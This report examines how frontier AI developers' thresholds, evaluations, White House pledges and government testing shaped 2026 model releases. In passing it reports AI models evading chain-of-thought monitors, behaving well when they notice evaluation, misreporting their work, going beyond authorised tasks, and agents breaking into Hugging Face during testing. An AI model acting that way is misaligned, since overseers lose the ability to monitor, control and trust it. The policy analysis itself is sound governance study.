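OpenAI did have a written rule. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It had come to that view the night before, after a few days of evaluations and advice from experts. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

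- It can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than the level below, High.

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when only the developer's own staff use it. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It acted on a suspicion rather than a finding, much as Anthropic had when it activated ASL-3. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, which an official described to Axios as voluntary.

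OpenAI also had a second reason to tighten security. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had already paused some training and begun rebuilding its research systems because of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly separates the effects of the attack from those of the Critical finding. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models used tools. On 7 August, because of the Critical finding, it extended this to everything Astra did with tools. It also applied its strictest security requirements to all Astra work, and eleven days later a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to meet them. The framework led to these additions, though probably not to the security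 drive as a whole.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the system raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that the new security standards as a whole have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the company's own account, but it would be odd for it to invent delays shortly before a stock market listing.

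By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports these results and says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

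Two days later OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers within days. It restricted only the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it considers the safeguards sufficient, and it decided that Astra's were. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters in addition to the model's own refusals.

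The threshold changed how OpenAI developed Astra and which functions it sold to which customers. It probably also delayed the launch, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI had not announced a date. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning.

Another test result did not delay the release at all. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's, and the model sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI counted this among the most important facts about the launch and said it would not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that its models are aligned. It released Astra anyway, arguing that the worrying results came mostly from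 tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hide something, and that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than earlier models.

That position is defensible, but the contrast is also what one would expect if thresholds affect decisions. OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do about a Critical cyber result, and it did much of that. It had no comparable published rule for a model that is harder to monitor.

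Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on tests that the developer chooses. OpenAI judged that Astra was below the Critical level for biology, partly on the basis of four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra fell short of the mark set for each test, coming closest on one where it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls these marks preliminary. OpenAI was also retiring two older tests, one of them partly because early versions of the model had picked up a clue to the answers from a label in the test software. An outsider who wanted to challenge the rating would therefore have little to compare it with, though none of this suggests that OpenAI arranged the result.

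OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have been awkward. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the political pressure that August. Lieu was promoting a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, the European Union had just gained powers to inspect models and fine their makers, and the White House was working on its own framework. These pressures explain why OpenAI wanted to look careful, but not why it singled out one model on one particular day, which OpenAI's framework does explain. Competition, however, gave OpenAI a reason not to slow down. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins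 phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, news broke that it had dropped the plan. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than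 the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

These were tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what its users want and allow. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so they seem unlikely to have required the cancellation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI may well have had an internal rule, since with GPT-6 Astra it had introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely, and it had said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. But it has not published a standard like the one Jain described, so outsiders cannot check whether the company applied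 it consistently.

Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Customers want this persistence in an agent that works alone for hours, but it can also lead the agent to continue when it should have stopped to ask.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI only briefly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared, and GPT-6 Astra remained available in the meantime. The timing was still inconvenient. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. The episode also did not stop OpenAI from releasing more capable models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra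 и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the company's first public model rated High for speeding up AI development, for which OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters.

Of the three decisions, this one is the most clearly linked to test results. OpenAI had set a month for the launch, but the tests went badly and the launch did not happen. The link to any outside recommendation is much weaker. Ordinary quality control might have produced the same result, because business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work. OpenAI's reputation was also at stake. Days earlier, it had disclosed another escape by an agent in training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed a slower pace of development that month.

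### Releases without a safety report

Developers publicise the launches they delay and have little reason to mention tests that changed nothing, so these three cases probably overstate how much test results affect release decisions. The releases of 2025 help correct this bias.

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. Yet OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models, particularly at programming. If a developer has to report only on its frontier models and also decides which models those are, it can avoid reporting on any model by not classifying it as frontier.

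Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model and its testing, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July without the usual report. US law did not require such reports at the time, and neither company withdrew its model because the report was late or missing. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the use of model cards and system cards was still uneven, and noted that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

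A company that has not published a report may still have run its tests. Google, for example, had presumably done most of its testing before it published anything. But people outside the company cannot use a report to influence a launch that has already happened, and even a report published on time usually comes out on the same day as the model, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model a week before its planned release because it wanted more time to test "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so the company cannot recall it after release. OpenAI's head of research gave this as the reason for holding the model to a higher standard. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, it is tempting to launch it and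 fix problems later.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly cited their own tests as reasons for their release decisions in 2026, though outsiders also tested their models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several groups, including government bodies, and says it incorporated their results into its overall risk assessment. That statement is too general to show that the results changed anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's Astra before its release and recorded the highest scores it had seen so far on several biology tests. OpenAI published the results and went ahead with the release.

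Outside testers have had more success in getting particular weaknesses fixed. In 2025 US government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI said that it fixed them within one business day. The company also has a standing programme in which its own staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks. It patches the ones they find and checks later models against them. This work is useful and changes what the public gets. But developers have good reason to welcome it, since a patch takes little work and a flaw that criminals find first may do a lot of damage. It is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when an outsider's finding is a reason not to launch.

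The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two of OpenAI's earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on. According to Mint, the institute stressed that no real system was attacked. But Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test, which used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in to see whether the models would go after forbidden targets. Sol did so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

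Both results can be true, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI had tried to learn from the Hugging Face attack when it prepared Astra, so Astra may have been especially likely to do well on a test modelled on that attack. Transformer also points out that Astra is remarkably good at noticing when it is being evaluated and might be behaving well for that reason. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the trap related to the model's training, and added that an absence of failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

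The system card covers the institute's testing, so OpenAI had at least some of the findings when it released the model. It deserves credit for publishing them. But there is no sign that the findings changed the launch date or the terms of customer access, and OpenAI still advertised Astra as its most aligned model. The institute's work may have led to stronger monitoring that OpenAI has not attributed to it. On the public evidence, OpenAI weighed the institute's unfavourable result against its own favourable one and based its decision on its own result.

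Evaluators have little leverage when they disagree with a developer, because they can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, so that the companies will want to keep working with them. This is stronger evidence than most statements by participants, because METR's influence depends on its reputation for independence and its staff have nothing obvious to gain by casting doubt on that independence. Saurous did not say that METR had ever softened a finding, but the pressure could affect earlier decisions, such as which tests an evaluator asks for or how hard it pushes for a delay.

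CalMatters reports that in November a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed that the state license auditors and consider having its officials assign them to developers. If officials assigned the auditors, developers would still pay the fees but could no longer drop an auditor for being difficult.

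## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

The leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the Accord, each company agreed to hire an outside auditor of its choice by the end of that year. President Biden had obtained a similar agreement in 2023, with more promises from a larger group of companies. Researchers have since checked how many of the 2023 promises the companies could show they had kept, which gives some idea of what to expect from the Accord.

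### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on all eight pledges.

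| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Make AI-generated audio and images recognisable | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limitations and the results of safety tests | 64% |
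| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate people about it | 35% |

To get these figures, Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from the White House document and answered yes or no to whether each company had done what the phrase described. They counted only the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 as evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and phrase, and they agreed on 363.

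The promise on model weights was scored on three phrases, each worth one point. One phrase commits companies to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", which would look for employees who might steal or leak the weights. Anthropic got this point because its responsible scaling policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence of a programme covering Nova, its flagship model. Anthropic also got the point for cybersecurity practices but missed the one for limiting access to the weights, because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. Its two points gave it 67 percent on this promise, and each added 3.3 percentage points to its overall score.

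OpenAI came first overall with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last with four points, or 13 percent. The average was 53 percent.

The table gives two figures for model weights because the study is inconsistent. Its introduction puts the average at 17 percent and lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points. Its results section puts the average at 22.9 percent, which matches a table that gives Palantir all three points. Either figure would be the lowest average among the eight promises.

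The highest figure, for making AI-generated content recognisable, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models had nothing to label and got full marks. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without that promise it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77 percent. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was still about 84 percent.

### What a point is worth

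A company that scored zero may have kept its promise without saying so publicly. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to reveal how it detects theft. The alarming result on model weights is therefore among the least reliable. But the need for secrecy can't justify every zero, because for each of the three points on weights, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it.

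A company may have earned a point for something it would have done without the pledge. All 16 earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to attract customers. The policy that mentions Anthropic's insider risk programme took effect two months after Anthropic signed, so the pledge could have prompted it, but Anthropic had its own reasons for writing that policy. Part of the researchers' search also covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed.

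The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the White House mostly recruited companies that were already doing much of what it asked. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* similarly reports that the firms were probably going to work on many of these issues anyway. But the article credits the promises with some effect on openness, citing progress updates from Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024.

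These scores cover the period to the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index graded nine companies, but on different criteria, so comparing the two would not show whether a company had become better at keeping these promises.

### After the change of president

After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they made to Biden. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to posts in which Sam Altman congratulated Trump. Amazon and Salesforce spoke in general terms about responsible AI. IBM argued against burdensome rules, including mandatory third-party audits among them. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

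None of the companies whose replies FedScoop printed renounced the promises, but this is only weak evidence that they meant to keep them, because renouncing them would have brought bad publicity and staying vague had no downside. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the promises. One privacy specialist told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the issues even if the promises lapsed. That suggests that much of the work would continue, but also that the promises had not been the main reason for it.

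### The Accord of September 2026

Dario Amodei signed the new agreement for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Of the six companies, only xAI had not made the 2023 pledges. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 pledges but did not sign the new agreement.

The text is one page long and describes four "layers of controls and audits". The first is the company's internal controls, which should detect it if a model in training breaks into a computer system it was not meant to access. These controls also cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that separately assesses whether the controls are "operating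 as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the Accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and is not supervised by any federal agency. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard, the companies also have no common auditor or agreed method of testing. One company could hire a firm to spend months attacking its models while another hired a firm to read its policies and interview a few managers, and both would have met the pledge.

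Auditors have objected to this gap. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, calls it a "giant loophole" in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from an industry that would gain from a rule requiring qualified auditors. But the concern about undercutting is consistent with what METR's Rif Saurous told the California Senate about the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with developers.

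AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the agreed measures in some form, or had promised them before. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. It also points out that Amodei had just called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, a stronger measure than an audit on terms the company sets.

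### The target dates

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The White House then announced target dates, as Reuters reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
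- By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the Accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. Their order is a little odd, though, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check against, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due. An auditor hired early might help write the standards, which would be useful, but it would then be checking a system it had helped design. It is also unclear from the White House's statement whether "minimum internal standards" means one set for all six companies or a separate set for each.

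Even if all six companies hire auditors on time, the Accord may not be the reason. Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed hacking incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and an audit is an obvious way to reassure customers after that. A change at xAI would be the most informative, since it released Grok 4 without the usual safety report and had made no promises in 2023, but the Illinois law could explain that change too.

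### Whether the Accord corrects the faults of 2023

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the first set of pledges. A pledge should state its goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it. It should also fit the companies that make it and let the public check whether they have kept it.

The 2026 Accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges in some places. Whether a company has an auditor or a board committee has a yes-or-no answer, unlike whether it kept the 2023 promise to work on "advancing privacy". But the wording of the controls is as loose as before. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they must be "robust" and cover "areas like" cybersecurity. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so it could set a modest aim and pass an audit by meeting it.

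The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could supply the missing detail. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors would be agreeing on how to run part of their business. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer the standards to stay general.

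The Accord is better targeted than the 2023 promises. Biden's White House asked companies that mostly did not develop models to protect model weights. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could argue that most of the text did not apply to it. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The Accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and most of the leading US developers signed it. Nvidia, known mainly for its chips, fits that description slightly less well, and the Accord does not cover Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign.

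If anything, public verification has become harder. In 2023 the companies promised to report publicly on their models' limitations and safety tests. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so if the auditor finds that the controls do not work, the public may never know. Wang and colleagues had suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they had done for each item and, ideally, which of those actions they would not have taken without the promise. Anthropic keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions, so this can be done. The December statement calls only for companies to announce a process for their internal controls.

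According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same principles. AI Central warns that if that happened, the signatories would have written rules that suit large companies with existing safety staff, while smaller rivals would have to build everything from scratch. But a law could at least require the companies to publish what their auditors find.

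### Broken pledges as consumer deception

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a pledge even if the pledge document has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the first pledges, argues that the FTC could use this power against a signatory that broke its pledge.

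A deceptive promise can be in a blog post or a speech as well as a contract, and it can be a promise to follow voluntary principles. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. In 2023 executives affirmed their promises at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC would judge such statements by the overall impression they leave on a reasonable consumer, so careful drafting would not necessarily protect a company.

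The commentary acknowledges that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave room for evasion. The FTC would also have to show that the statement was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, the test described in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A company could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a pledge made at the White House. That argument is weaker for the Accord, whose text refers to building "trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg also wrote that the Accord should give people more confidence in the technology.

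The December dates also strengthen the argument. If a company claimed in January to have hired an independent auditor when it had not, its statement would be plainly false, much like a false claim to be in Privacy Shield. A claim to have robust controls would be much harder to prove false. A company that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably be safe, at least for what it did afterwards, because its customers would know it had left.

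Even if the FTC won, it might not be able to do much. The Supreme Court has held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not allow the agency to recover money. *FTC Oversight Hearing* reports that the agency's commissioners pressed Congress to restore that power, and describes a case about intimate images shared without consent in which the FTC won an injunction but could not obtain what would have been millions of dollars for the victims. An injunction against an AI company might still be useful because it would turn a voluntary promise into a court order. But it would come after the harm, and it might do little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

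The FTC also might not bring a case. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to review earlier investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold a tool for generating customer reviews, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has argued that the agency has no authority to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve*.

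These facts matter less than they seem to, because the Rytr order concerned what people might do with a product, and Ferguson's FTC still pursues companies for false statements about their products. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* gives the example of Workado, which settled allegations that it had misled people about how well its AI product performed. Ferguson has also said that the agency should enforce existing law against illegal conduct involving AI as it would against any other illegal conduct. A broken pledge would be a false statement, so it is the kind of conduct the agency still pursues.

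The stronger doubt is about the FTC's independence. Ferguson is one of four officials leading the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he helps run the administration's AI policy while heading the agency that would have to sue a signatory. At the end of September the FTC confirmed that it is investigating several AI companies, including for possible deception. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, advised treating the news "with a huge grain of salt". In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she says Ferguson has stated that the president alone decides what the agency does. Khan is a critic of the administration, but if she has described his position correctly, the FTC is unlikely to sue over an agreement that Trump signed unless he wants it to.

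State attorneys general have nearly identical powers over deception and do not answer to the president, so they are the more plausible enforcers. They would still have to find out that a company had broken its promise, and under the Accord the best evidence would be in reports to the company's own board.

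## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

Under the Accord of September 2026, developers choose the auditors who check them. AI safety researchers have also proposed that governments test powerful models themselves before release. The United States and Britain each set up a body to do this in November 2023, and developers in both countries still submit their models voluntarily. In June 2026, however, the US government used export law and direct requests to get Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and OpenAI to delay a launch. Its testing programme seems to have played little part.

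### Reporting duties under Biden

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers training very large AI models to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The order did not require developers to let the government test their models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

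The duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the governance consultant De Mooy (2026) explains that regulators like this kind of threshold because a developer can measure computing power and knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold. But a developer can plan its training to stay just below the threshold, and as algorithms improve, a model needs less computing power to reach the same ability. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous abilities with very little computing power.

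The AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, was responsible for the testing. According to a study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, summarised in *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), government status helps such institutes get access to leading models, but they have very little regulatory authority and need good relations with the companies they test. Critics worry that this makes them less impartial. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to submit new models to the American institute before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

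### What outlasted the change of president

President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duties. The institute and voluntary testing continued. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

The binding part of Biden's policy therefore disappeared. It depended on an order that the next president could cancel in a day. Repealing the order did not affect the testing agreements, which depended on the companies' consent. Testing also suited a president who wanted few rules, because it showed officials what the models could do for an attacker without blocking any releases. It was also cheap, as the centre's budget is $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

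The companies probably had their own reasons to continue. Government testers find flaws that developers want to fix before criminals discover them, and government testing can reassure customers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit models. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) notes that the details later disappeared from the department's website. xAI's agreement is the most surprising of the three, given the company's record on safety reporting. It came about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and worry about that model may have contributed.

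The centre was in poor shape by then. The administration had hired a new director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Government testing has continued under the new president, but the centre no longer publishes the results.

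### The order of 2 June 2026

For more than a year, Trump's policy was to leave AI companies alone and discourage states from regulating them. Then Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Mondaq says OpenAI added to the concern by announcing its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. By mid-May the Treasury was consulting banks about an executive order, and officials had met Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss cybersecurity.

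Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, saying he disliked parts of the text and did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, which Mondaq describes as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical, so the shorter period may have been most of what the opponents won.

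The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the testing process. The process begins when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether it passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order places the 30 days before this limited release, though news reports often described them as coming before the later public launch.

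The order does not specify what should happen if a model does badly. It gives the government no new power to stop a release, and one clause rules out reading the testing section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The benchmark also covers only cyberattacks. Researchers had asked for tests on biological weapons and on models that escape their developers' control as well, so the government adopted a narrow version of their proposal.

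Trump's threshold is in one respect closer than Biden's to what researchers wanted, because it depends on what a model can do rather than on how much computing power was used to train it. But the threshold is classified, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will cross it. De Mooy argues that this much secrecy is unnecessary. American export rules have long set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

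The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the agencies concerned and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would take longer and cost more, but the assessors would not need a developer's goodwill to keep the work.

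The companies praised the order. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "gets the balance right", but on the same day OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI had both safety and business in mind. Large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones, and the reviews might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Still, OpenAI would not have needed to call for mandatory testing if it had only wanted to please the White House.

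### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power and placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

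On 26 June the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models".

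OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. On 26 June it said it was delaying the full launch at the government's request and giving the model only to a small group of partners, whose details it had shared with officials. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration was to approve customers case by case. Altman said extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). According to De Mooy, the restricted launch lasted two weeks.

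These are clear cases of a government changing what companies released. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, and OpenAI put off a launch it wanted. Both companies acted against their immediate interest, a test that few cases in AI safety meet. The cases are much weaker evidence that the recommendation for governments to test models had this effect. The government had not yet designed its testing framework, and in Anthropic's case the reported trigger was Amazon's finding. One company acted because of an export order, and the other because of a request that was hard to refuse.

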